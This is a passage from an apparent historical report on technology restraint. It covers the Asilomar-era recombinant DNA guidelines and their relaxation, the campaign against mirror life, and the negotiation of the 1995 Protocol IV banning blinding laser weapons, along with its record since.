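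The historian Susan Wright has criticised these experiments, as the environmental magazine Grist reports. At a meeting to plan the tests, one scientist said that using bacteria known to cause disease would be the wrong direction politically, "even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist adds that some test animals developed tumours. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the group was injecting animals with the DNA of a virus already known to cause tumours. *Science* published the group's tumour tests in hamsters in 1979, so Grist is wrong to say that the results never appeared in a major journal.

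Wright's complaint about the choice of bacteria is stronger. Testing a weakened strain shows whether work with that strain is safe, which was what most laboratories needed to know. It reveals little about the risk of putting the same DNA into a hardier bacterium that already lives in people. At an NIH press conference in 1979, the research was described as "perfectly safe", which went well beyond what the mouse experiments had shown.

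### How far the rules loosened

The NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines on 22 December 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. It lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It also allowed anyone to propose further changes, which the RAC would consider in an open meeting. After that, the NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more classes of experiments, generally lowered the containment required for the rest, and reduced the need for prior approval. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching some of them.

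The polyoma tests probably had less influence on the first relaxation of the rules, in 1978, than people tend to think. Their results were not published until 1979, the same year the NIH issued its formal plan for assessing the risks. The 1978 revision seems to have rested more on the Falmouth consensus and on several years of uneventful laboratory work.

Eighteen months passed between Falmouth and the revision. In that time the NIH published two drafts, held meetings on viruses and plant diseases, mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, considered 170 replies and held a public hearing. Such a long process is a real drawback of careful rule-making, and James Watson later recalled that "for a couple of years I just thought about regulations, not about science". But revising the guidelines this way was probably still faster than getting Congress to amend a statute.

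### Bacteria that were tougher than they looked

One of the precautions turned out to be less effective than scientists thought. The easiest way to weaken *E. coli* is to delete a gene it needs to make some nutrient, so that it starves outside the laboratory. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that an escaped strain can get the nutrient from wild *E. coli*. These bacteria still have the gene, live in the same places an escaped strain would reach, such as guts and sewers, and spill the nutrient when they break open. Church and his colleagues mixed disabled strains with broken-up wild bacteria, and the disabled strains survived.

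This matters because the case for weakened bacteria depended on a tiny survival rate. If nutrients from wild bacteria raised that rate from one in ten million to one in ten thousand (both figures are illustrative), an accident that released 100,000 bacteria would leave about ten survivors. At the lower rate, a hundred such accidents would leave about one. The tests that persuaded regulators could easily have missed this effect if they measured survival without wild bacteria nearby.

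### Was it a success?

Grace separates several questions that people tend to treat as one, starting with whether the danger was real. For laboratory accidents, it seems not to have been. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments in 30 years without a documented hazard to public health.

Genetic engineering can still go wrong by accident. Researchers working on mousepox once added an immune-system gene to the virus, expecting to make it less harmful, and made it more deadly. Recombinant DNA has also been used deliberately to cause harm. After the fall of the Soviet Union, it emerged that Soviet weapons scientists had used it to engineer more dangerous bacteria and viruses. Baltimore had kept weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, although they proved a more real threat than the accidents the conference spent three and a half days discussing.

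It is harder to say whether the fear was reasonable. Berg says his committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". Many of his colleagues now say they should have known better, partly because microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. Biologists had not established that in 1975, so it is a bit unfair to blame them for not knowing it. Grace finds the experts divided and tentatively sides with the majority view at the time, that the risk was worth acting on.

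The fact that nobody could say the risk was zero is a weak justification on its own, because the same is true of almost any experiment. A better defence of the moratorium is that it delayed some experiments by only about seven months, while the loss it guarded against was a new infectious cancer, so even a small probability could justify it. This defence works less well for the strict rules that stayed in place after mid-1977, when the experts had already agreed that K-12 was harmless.

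If the danger had been real, the precautions would have helped somewhat, but Grace shows that how much depends on how bad the danger was. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If it causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of them, but if the first escape is enough to destroy civilisation, they delay the end by about a month. Only near-perfect containment or a permanent stop to the research would prevent a catastrophe like that.

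It isn't clear that the scientists would have stopped. They wanted to get on with their experiments, and some thought it wrong in principle to restrict research. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who raised the original alarm, admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

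Molecular biology had attracted chemists and physicists with little training in handling microbes, and the guidelines made them learn. Hardly anyone had been aiming for this, but it was the least disputed benefit. Berg and Church both count it among the most important results of Asilomar, and it would have been worth having even if everyone had known that recombinant DNA was harmless.

### The case against letting scientists decide

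Critics object that the people who wanted to do the research decided what counted as a risk and who could discuss it. They say the scientists' good record on accidents does not answer this objection. Krimsky suggests that the Asilomar organisers declined to publish a dissenting view at length because visible disagreement might have invited outsiders to take over. Science for the People continued the argument in court, suing the NIH for issuing the guidelines without an environmental impact statement.

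Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is scientific self-regulation, not any particular rule. He thinks this approach secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run.

The defenders reply that biologists won trust by being open. They drew attention to the dangers of their own work, let journalists watch, and put up with real delays, although they had good reason to keep quiet. In return, Berg says, they got guidelines that suited the research and that the NIH could relax as evidence came in.

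The defenders have a strong case on flexibility, since it is hard to imagine Congress revising a law every three months. Their claim about trust is weaker. Fredrickson describes about five years of "recriminations and anxiety" after the conference, with fights in Ann Arbor, Cambridge and Paris and attempts to get courts to forbid the research. Some participants came away bitter, and Singer reportedly said she would not touch another public policy issue for 100 years.

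The NIH eventually conceded part of the critics' case. The RAC began with 14 members, all scientists, and added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976 at its own suggestion. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 members and reserved at least six places for people who knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Every local biosafety committee also had to include two people from outside the institution. The rules kept getting looser after the outsiders joined, so wider participation did not have to lead to stricter regulation.

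### Repeating Asilomar

Berg came to doubt that anyone could repeat the conference. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* quotes him as saying that it worked because scientists settled the issue before "an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed". He thought newer controversies involve more money and deeper conflicts over values.

The Spirit of Asilomar summit marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference with a three-day meeting in California in February 2025. Participants spent the next three months drafting separate "entreaties" rather than trying to agree on a single statement. Any entreaty that at least 10 percent of attendees endorsed was accepted. There were 27, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. They covered subjects that the 1975 organisers had excluded or barely touched,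 including biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and the use of AI in biology.

The summit therefore addressed the complaint about narrowness, but its texts gave regulators much less to act on, because each needed the support of only one attendee in ten. No funding body had promised to enforce the results, either. In 1975, by contrast, nearly everyone in the room voted for one document, and the NIH adopted it the next day.

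A closer successor is the campaign against mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things generally build their proteins and DNA from only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

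In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that they called for a moratorium and a public discussion. Some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, much as Berg had dropped his own experiment. The group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

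The big difference from 1974 is that mirror life does not exist yet, whereas Berg's committee was worried about experiments that laboratories were already planning. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Restraint now would be the rarest kind of early action, taken before the technology exists. It is not quite the example AI Impacts was looking for, though, because many prominent scientists already share the concern.

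As of late 2026 the restraints seem to be mostly voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for work to create mirror organisms, ECOticias reports. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But preventing it is proving difficult, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Individual mirror molecules might make good medicines, and research on them could also bring a mirror cell closer, so scientists disagree about where to stop.

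They also have to decide how soon to involve governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends negotiating an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want US policymakers to pursue legislation and treaties alongside other measures, because laws and treaties take so long. The history of recombinant DNA gives some support to starting on laws early, since the voluntary rules came first and Congress never passed the law meant to extend them to everyone.

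## Blinding lasers, 1973–1995: how the ban was won

The biologists who worked with recombinant DNA restrained themselves, but the armies developing blinding lasers showed no wish to do so. The pressure for a ban therefore came from outside, mainly from Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Sweden raised the danger in the 1970s but made almost no progress for twenty years. Governments then finished a treaty text fourteen months after their first real discussion of one.

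### How a laser blinds

The front of the eye focuses visible and near-infrared laser light on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, much as a magnifying glass focuses sunlight. If a beam fills a pupil 7 millimetres wide and is focused to a spot a fiftieth of a millimetre wide, the spot is 350 times narrower than the pupil and the light on it is about 120,000 times more intense. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by the New York campaign group Human Rights Watch, gives a similar factor of 100,000. A beam too weak to hurt the skin can therefore burn the retina and leave a blind spot. A very short pulse also sends out a shock wave that bursts blood vessels, and the blood can block the remaining vision.

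The ICRC (1994) told governments that the weapons then under development could permanently blind a person a kilometre or more away. At that distance the beam could be about 50 centimetres wide, so a soldier would not need to aim very precisely. Farther away it would only dazzle, but the distance at which it stopped blinding people would vary with dust and weather, and nobody on a battlefield could tell what it was. Surgeons cannot repair a burnt retina. Goggles block only the wavelengths their makers expect, and a laser can switch between several. Binoculars make the injury worse because they direct more of the beam into the eye.

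By the 1990s armies could not easily do without lasers. Rangefinders measure the distance to a target by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, and McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, describes them as standard equipment on tanks and artillery. Target designators shine a laser spot on a target for a guided bomb or missile to follow. More accurate weapons can also spare civilians, so even the campaigners for a ban wanted to keep these devices.

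Many rangefinders could blind people too. The manual for the American M1 tank warned crews never to point its rangefinder at anyone and gave a hazardous range of 8,000 metres. Human Rights Watch describes a 19-year-old German civilian who saw a red flash while watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away, and lost part of his sight in both eyes. Accidents like his were early failures that showed what a laser aimed on purpose would do. The main difficulty in drafting a ban was telling rangefinders from weapons. Human Rights Watch conceded that no technical measurement could do this reliably, and proposed to go by each device's purpose.

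### Proposals that nobody took up

Sources differ on when the campaign began. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973, while other accounts start in 1986, when Sweden put a formal text to a Red Cross conference. According to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), Sweden had already argued at ICRC meetings in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 that blinding soldiers with lasers should be unlawful, but other countries doubted that anyone would build such weapons. The ICRC's president later recalled, in his address to the *Second Round Table of Experts on Battlefield Laser Weapons* (1991), that there had been too little information in the 1970s for any real analysis.

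That text, which Switzerland co-sponsored, would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer who negotiated for the ICRC, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She writes that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, while most knew nothing about them and thought they were science fiction. The conference settled for asking governments to take "the utmost care" in developing new weapons, without mentioning lasers. Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987, and at UN disarmament meetings in 1988, with no more success.

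Other governments were wrong to dismiss blinding lasers as science fiction. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), American companies had been working on laser weapons under military contracts since 1975 or 1976. But armies kept most of this work secret, so a foreign ministry in a country without a programme had little reason to believe Sweden.

On 29 September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, issued a formal opinion that soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind enemy soldiers. The text is in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The relevant rule, from the Hague Convention of 1907, forbids weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". Army lawyers argued that:

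- a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy, and the law does not require that the wounds of those who survive heal after the war;
- shell fragments, mines and bullets already blind people, and often kill them too, so a laser is the more humane weapon;
- a rangefinder may lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank, so it would be contradictory to forbid aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away;
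- countries had repeatedly declined to ban the weapon, and would not need a ban if it were already illegal.

The last argument is poor. Governments had mostly ignored Sweden because they did not believe in the weapon, not because they approved of it, and countries often write treaties to settle a point that existing law leaves doubtful. The argument about the tank is better, but the laws of war routinely treat deliberate and incidental harm differently. An attack on a bridge may be lawful even if it kills civilians nearby, while deliberately attacking those civilians is a crime. Some military manuals also prohibited incendiary weapons specifically against unprotected soldiers. The argument that lasers were more humane was the hardest to answer, and the ICRC spent several years on it.

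American officials objected to blinding lasers when the lasers were Soviet. In 1987 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger condemned the Soviet Union's possible development of them, and an unnamed official called the effect on morale "horrendous".

### What the experts settled

After the failure of 1986, ICRC staff began searching military journals for signs that the weapons were real. They found several, and the ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991.

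The first, in June 1989, brought together specialists in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law, who concluded only that the problem was serious enough to study properly. The second, a year later, covered the weapons, their range, and the prospects for treatment and protection. It established that destroying an optical sensor takes much the same energy and wavelengths as destroying an eye, so an army could call a weapon "anti-sensor" and still use it against people.

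In November 1990 the ICRC called a third meeting, at which doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. It did so because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to be blind than dead, and that blindness was no worse than other wounds. The doctors disagreed with the second claim. No artificial device replaces sight, and learning to live without it takes long training that many countries cannot offer. Most people who suddenly go blind also become severely depressed, which makes the training harder.

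The experts also estimated how many people the weapons might blind. Eye injuries had risen from about 0.5 percent of war injuries in the nineteenth century to between 5 and 9 percent in Vietnam. The ICRC reported that serious eye damage might account for 25 to 50 percent of all casualties if armies took up deliberate blinding. Human Rights Watch gives the same range for a different measure, the share of unprotected soldiers in battle who would suffer eye damage. Neither estimate is based on wartime experience, so they are best read as a warning that the number could be very large.

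The fourth meeting, in April 1991, dealt with the law. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity, which let them speak without committing their governments. They could not agree whether existing law forbade blinding lasers, but a large majority thought governments should regulate them anyway, preferably by adding a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Most also preferred to ban blinding as a method of warfare, rather than a particular kind of weapon, so that the rule would cover a rangefinder misused to blind people or some later invention. Human Rights Watch noticed that nobody at any of the meetings had argued that armies needed the weapons.

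The ICRC drafted a resolution for a Red Cross conference in late 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference. Informal talks had also been discouraging, as many officials readily accepted that war should spare civilians but found it odd to limit what could be done to soldiers, whom the enemy could lawfully kill. In 1993 the ICRC published the experts' findings as a book and sent it to every government, but it still had no forum in which to present its well-documented case.

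### A place at a landmine conference

The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from an effort to tighten the rules on landmines. In 1993 France and then a larger group of countries asked for a conference to review the CCW for that purpose. Their request did not mention lasers, but Sweden pressed hard and got a sentence that let the preparatory group consider other proposals once it had made progress on mines.

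In August 1994, at the third preparatory meeting, the group finally set aside a session for new protocols. Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people when serious damage to their eyesight was intended or expected. The ICRC proposed the shorter rule that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", together with a ban on using laser weapons against eyesight. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke supported some kind of ban, though many wanted wording that protected rangefinders. The group had planned only three preparatory meetings but added a fourth, in January 1995, because the mine talks were going slowly. The first proper negotiation on lasers took place at that meeting, so the delay over mines gave countries more time to negotiate the laser ban.

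By then 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having any protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". As Carnahan and Robertson (1996) note in *The Protocol On "Blinding Laser Weapons"*, the conference adopted new protocols by consensus, so a single determined government could have stopped this one.

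Meanwhile, the ICRC sought public support. Its book was too long for most politicians, so in September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed First World War soldiers blinded by poison gas. Hardly anyone had seen a laser casualty, but many people knew pictures like that one, so the cover linked a futuristic weapon to a familiar horror that countries had already banned.

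The ICRC's question-and-answer paper *Blinding laser weapons* disputed the claim that it is better to blind than to kill. Ordinary weapons do not kill everyone they hit. According to Peters, about 25 percent of casualties from weapons such as rifles die. So if a hundred soldiers are shot, around 25 die and many of the others recover, whereas a hundred soldiers blinded by lasers stay blind. The choice is therefore not between one death and one blinding, though some people might still prefer the blindings.

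The ICRC's stronger reply was that armies would use lasers alongside guns rather than instead of them. A soldier cannot tell from a distance whether the laser has worked, so he would probably shoot as well, and a blinded man is easy to hit. There might then be just as many deaths and a lot more blindness. This seems right for ordinary combat, but less obviously right for peacekeeping or a hostage rescue, where soldiers or police might use a laser to avoid shooting.

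Associations of doctors, blind people and veterans joined the campaign, including the World Medical Association and the Blinded Veterans Association. In June 1995 the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity each backed a ban as part of a resolution on landmines.

### Washington changes sides

In the spring of 1995, Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, put a blinding laser on sale, the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber". In a leaflet, Norinco advertised it as a way to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod. Norinco claimed it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and at up to five kilometres if the person was looking through a sevenfold telescope.

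The US Army had a weapon of its own close to production. The Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was mounted on an M16 rifle and weighed 42 pounds (about 19 kilograms). Army lawyers classed it as a weapon against optical equipment, but binoculars contain nothing for a laser to disable, and the beam passes through the glass to the person looking through them. The Army itself stated that the LCMS could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

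According to Doswald-Beck, news like this helped the campaign, because government ministries could no longer dismiss the weapon as something for the distant future. A rifle attachment and a product at an arms fair also made it hard to believe that only a few advanced armies would ever have one. The same news could have started an arms race instead. The US Marine Corps was already asking for a laser weapon because it feared other countries' lasers.

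In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, several of them previously unknown to the public. It had obtained some of the evidence, including a legal review of the LCMS, under the Freedom of Information Act. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already written to the administration the previous winter to press for a ban. President Clinton replied in February that talks on lasers would divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this reason unconvincing because the three were among the leading opponents of landmines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter urging Secretary of Defense William Perry to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind.

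When the military sent three experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, the commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, also raised doubts and would not let his troops use them to dazzle or temporarily blind anyone. Arkin describes an "intense and often emotional debate" inside the Pentagon that summer.

On 31 August the Army awarded a contract worth $16.8 million for 50 working LCMS units and 25 training versions, the first step in a programme of about 2,500. (Arkin gives lower figures for the contract.) The next day, three weeks before the Vienna conference, Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited "lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported talks on a ban.

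The reversal probably had two main causes. The first was that the United States had little to lose. By some estimates it had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one, and the Army was preparing to buy the LCMS without having worked out tactics for it. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke weakens it, and the operator can't easily see whether he has hit anything. Perry found little enthusiasm among senior officers. Jan Lodal, one of his deputies, said many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

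The other cause was political pressure. The weapons had been of doubtful use for years, yet the United States still opposed any treaty in January 1995, so doubts about their usefulness cannot by themselves explain the change. The exposure of the programmes and the letters from Congress seem to have forced senior officials to look at a policy that few of them had thought about. Most of the detailed accounts come from campaigners, which calls for some caution. Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, Peters represented Human Rights Watch in Vienna, and Arkin was one of its consultants. Still, Lodal's remark supports the view that the Pentagon found the weapon easy to give up.

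### The treaty, article by article

The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Cornelio Sommaruga, the ICRC's president, wanted the weapons "banned before the disaster begins", as Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*. China had given little sign of its position, but on the second day its delegate said it was ready to negotiate. The German ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann chaired the talks on lasers and set aside only four half-day sessions for them. The talks produced Protocol IV, which has four short articles.

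Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision". Both phrases came from Perry's announcement. Delegates disagreed about what the first one meant. The Americans said it covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose, and Britain preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's request, the conference wrote the American meaning into the text, so the ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's sole combat function or one of several.

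The phrase "unenhanced vision" opened a loophole. It means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The Americans wanted the term so that armies could go on using lasers against optical systems. A weapon designed only to blind people looking through binoculars or gunsights therefore seems to fall outside the ban.

Article 1 also forbids countries to transfer blinding lasers to anyone. Austria pushed for this, pointing out that a country bound by the treaty could otherwise sell the weapons to one that was not. Several delegations thought a transfer ban would complicate matters, but agreed after consulting their governments. Peters calls Protocol IV the first treaty to outlaw both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

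**Article 2** requires countries to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people when they use any laser system, including by training their troops. The January draft was much stronger and would have prohibited using any laser beam against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said that it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make its weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims of blinding than about possible war criminals.

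Germany then tried to help by proposing a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people. China thought this too weak, because it would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. After further drafts, a small group of the most interested countries worked out the final wording on the evening of 3 October and presented it to everyone else as the only version possible. The new article places the duty on governments rather than soldiers, which met the British and American objection, but it replaces the earlier draft's prohibition with a requirement to take precautions.

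**Article 3** exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers. Hardly anyone objected to that in principle, since countries did not intend to give up rangefinders. That same evening, the group added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment", apparently to win agreement on Article 2. Human rights campaigners protested that this would excuse the weapons they were worried about. Doswald-Beck argues that it does not, because a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them unharmed and blinds the person holding them, so the blinding is direct and cannot be incidental. Her reading makes sense, but it doesn't solve the whole problem, because the main ban in Article 1 protects only unenhanced vision.

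Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling. It sets the threshold at visual acuity of less than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have covered only more severe injuries.

John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against using visual acuity at all. Acuity measures how blurred a person's vision is, which suits diseases such as cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. He wanted a description of what the victim could no longer do. Some delegations insisted they needed a figure to judge whether anyone had violated the treaty, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too. The conference used both a description and a figure.

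An injury from the 1991 Gulf War shows how narrow the combined wording is. An American soldier looking through a laser rangefinder with his left eye saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in that eye. The rangefinder enhanced his vision, and he could presumably still see well with both eyes open. His injury would probably not count as permanent blindness under the treaty, even if someone had caused it on purpose.

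### What the supporters gave up

Fifteen countries stated that they would have liked a stricter text. These were the main proposals that failed:

| Proposal | Supporters | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban blinding itself as a method of warfare | The ICRC, France, Germany and many others | Britain and the United States feared charges against soldiers, and the Americans called the phrase ambiguous |
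| Ban production | Ten countries | Four countries said it would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it |
| Require countries to consult one another about compliance | Austria and India | Lack of time |
| Apply the ban in all circumstances, including peacetime | Austria and several others | Countries settled for including civil wars, but lost even that wording when the landmine talks stalled |

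The loss of the general rule was probably the most serious, because it would have covered blinding with any device, whether or not the victim was looking through binoculars. The American complaint about ambiguity was weak because, as Peters points out, an important 1977 treaty on the laws of war already had a whole section on methods and means of warfare. The objection may have had little to do with lasers, since Doswald-Beck traces it to trouble that the same phrase had caused the United States over the Chemical Weapons Convention.

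The case against a production ban was more reasonable. Inspectors would have had to enter factories and decide whether a device was a weapon or a rangefinder, which even the experts could not do from its technical features alone. But countries can ban production without inspections, as they did for biological weapons in 1972. Though hard to enforce, such a ban would at least have made an openly advertised product like Norinco's illegal.

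The missing rule soon led to a dispute. On 1 November 1995 W. Hays Parks, the Army lawyer who had drafted the 1988 opinion, wrote that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser. He argued that countries had meant to prohibit only mass blinding. Leahy and Evans complained that this interpretation would make the treaty "meaningless". In May 1996 Perry rejected it and said that his department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

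The supporters accepted these losses because otherwise there would probably have been no treaty in 1995. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October, and it came into force in July 1998, after twenty countries had agreed to be bound. Doswald-Beck counts it as the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since 1868, when a group of countries outlawed small exploding bullets. That is slightly too strong, since Britain had put a laser on its warships in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots, and there were unconfirmed reports of laser blinding in the Iran-Iraq War.

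The Pentagon also went further than it had to. On 5 October, the day the laser committee finished its text in Vienna, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Army to end the LCMS programme, five weeks after the Army had signed the production contract. Human Rights Watch had suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect the LCMS, and the Army could have argued that a weapon against optical equipment was still legal.

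## Blinding lasers after 1995: did the ban matter?

The US Army's rifle-mounted laser programme ended before Protocol IV bound any country. Hungary became the twentieth country to ratify the protocol on 30 January 1998, and it came into force on 30 July, the date given in the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The first twenty countries, listed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998), include Cambodia, Panama and the Holy See. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was among them, although all five had reportedly worked on blinding lasers.

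The big powers joined the protocol later, China in November 1998 and the United States only in 2009. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, counted 104 parties and listed no permanent member of the UN Security Council among the militarily significant countries outside it. By March 2025 there were 111 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's table *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Iran, North Korea and Syria had not joined even the parent convention, so the protocol could not bind them.

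The parties promised little. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol provides for no inspections or penalties and does not forbid stockpiling, so a government could lawfully stockpile blinding lasers in secret. The protocol also applies only in armed conflict, which at first meant wars between countries. A later amendment to the parent convention, which 90 countries had accepted by March 2025, added civil wars.

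### Was the weapon really unused?

In 1998 the ICRC repeated Doswald-Beck's claim that countries had banned blinding lasers before they were used in battle. Watts makes the stronger but doubtful claim that no state had even deployed them in combat.

Doswald-Beck describes the Laser Dazzle Sight, fitted to British warships, as a blinding laser that the navy deployed. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Argentine pilots complained of being dazzled during the Falklands War of 1982. But Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, told Margaret Thatcher in a secret letter of January 1983 that the navy had rushed a dazzling laser to the South Atlantic and had not used it in action. The government released the letter some thirty years later. In January 1995 it had told Parliament only that it investigated temporary dazzling in 1983 and later abandoned tests of one system, which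 is hard to reconcile with a laser already at sea in 1982. Public statements about these weapons are therefore weak evidence on their own.

The United States sent prototypes to the Gulf War in 1991 and did not use them either. The evidence for other reported uses is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists mentions claims that Soviet-built lasers blinded Chinese soldiers fighting Vietnam in the 1970s, and writes that Iraqi lasers injured more than 4,000 Iranians in the 1980s. It cites no source for either. More than 4,000 injuries should have left many medical records, and some of them could have come from rangefinders, which the protocol allows.

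Countries banned blinding lasers before anyone is known to have used them on any serious scale, but after at least two armed forces had taken lasers to a war. Human Rights Watch describes the protocol more carefully than the ICRC did, as a pre-emptive ban on "a weapon still in development".

### The record since the ban

The Chinese ZM-87 was the only blinding laser openly on sale in 1995. Doswald-Beck wrote the following year that there were "indications" that Norinco had withdrawn it, and that she knew of no evidence of similar programmes elsewhere. Her account is encouraging but not conclusive, because she had worked for years to get the treaty. In 2003 the US military reported that lasers had illuminated two of its Apache helicopters near the border between North and South Korea, and some press reports said the source might have been a ZM-87. Nobody was hurt and nobody recovered the device.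 If it was a ZM-87, at least one had left China. The protocol now forbids China to transfer such a weapon, but it would not stop North Korea from using one.

Most other accusations involve ships and aircraft of countries that were not at war with each other.

| When and where | What the accuser reported | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997, between Canada and the US state of Washington | A Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries after photographing a Russian merchant ship from a helicopter | American investigators found the officer's injury consistent with a laser but could not trace it to the ship |
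| May 2018, Djibouti | Lasers from near a Chinese base gave two American aircrew minor eye injuries | China denied it |
| February 2022, north of Australia | A Chinese warship pointed a laser at an Australian patrol aircraft | China denied it, and Australia reported no injuries |
| February 2023, South China Sea | A Chinese coast guard ship's green laser temporarily blinded sailors on a Philippine ship | There is video of the light. China called it a harmless hand-held device |
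| July 2025, Red Sea | A Chinese warship pointed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft | China denied it, and Germany reported no injuries |
| November 2025, north of Scotland | A Russian ship pointed lasers at British air force pilots | Britain reported no injuries |

Protocol IV covers none of these incidents, because none took place in an armed conflict. Even in wartime, the accuser would have to show that the laser was designed to cause permanent blindness. VERA Files' *China outlaws of the sea*, a Philippine opinion column, accuses China of breaking the protocol in the South China Sea, claiming that the protocol prohibits blinding as a method of warfare. The ICRC proposed such a prohibition, but the Vienna conference did not adopt it. Pointing a laser at someone else's ship is dangerous and hostile, but it does not show that the ban has failed.

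A flash in the cockpit is also poor evidence of a military weapon, because anyone can buy a laser pointer. The US Federal Aviation Administration had recorded 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft in 2026 by mid-September, about 17 a day, with no fighting on US soil (Washenko, *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*, 2026). The US Air Force decided to issue protective eyewear after a surge in such incidents (Rachel Cohen, *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge*, 2023). Accusations against a particular warship are more credible because the aircrew can see where the beam comes from, though they usually can't tell what produced it.

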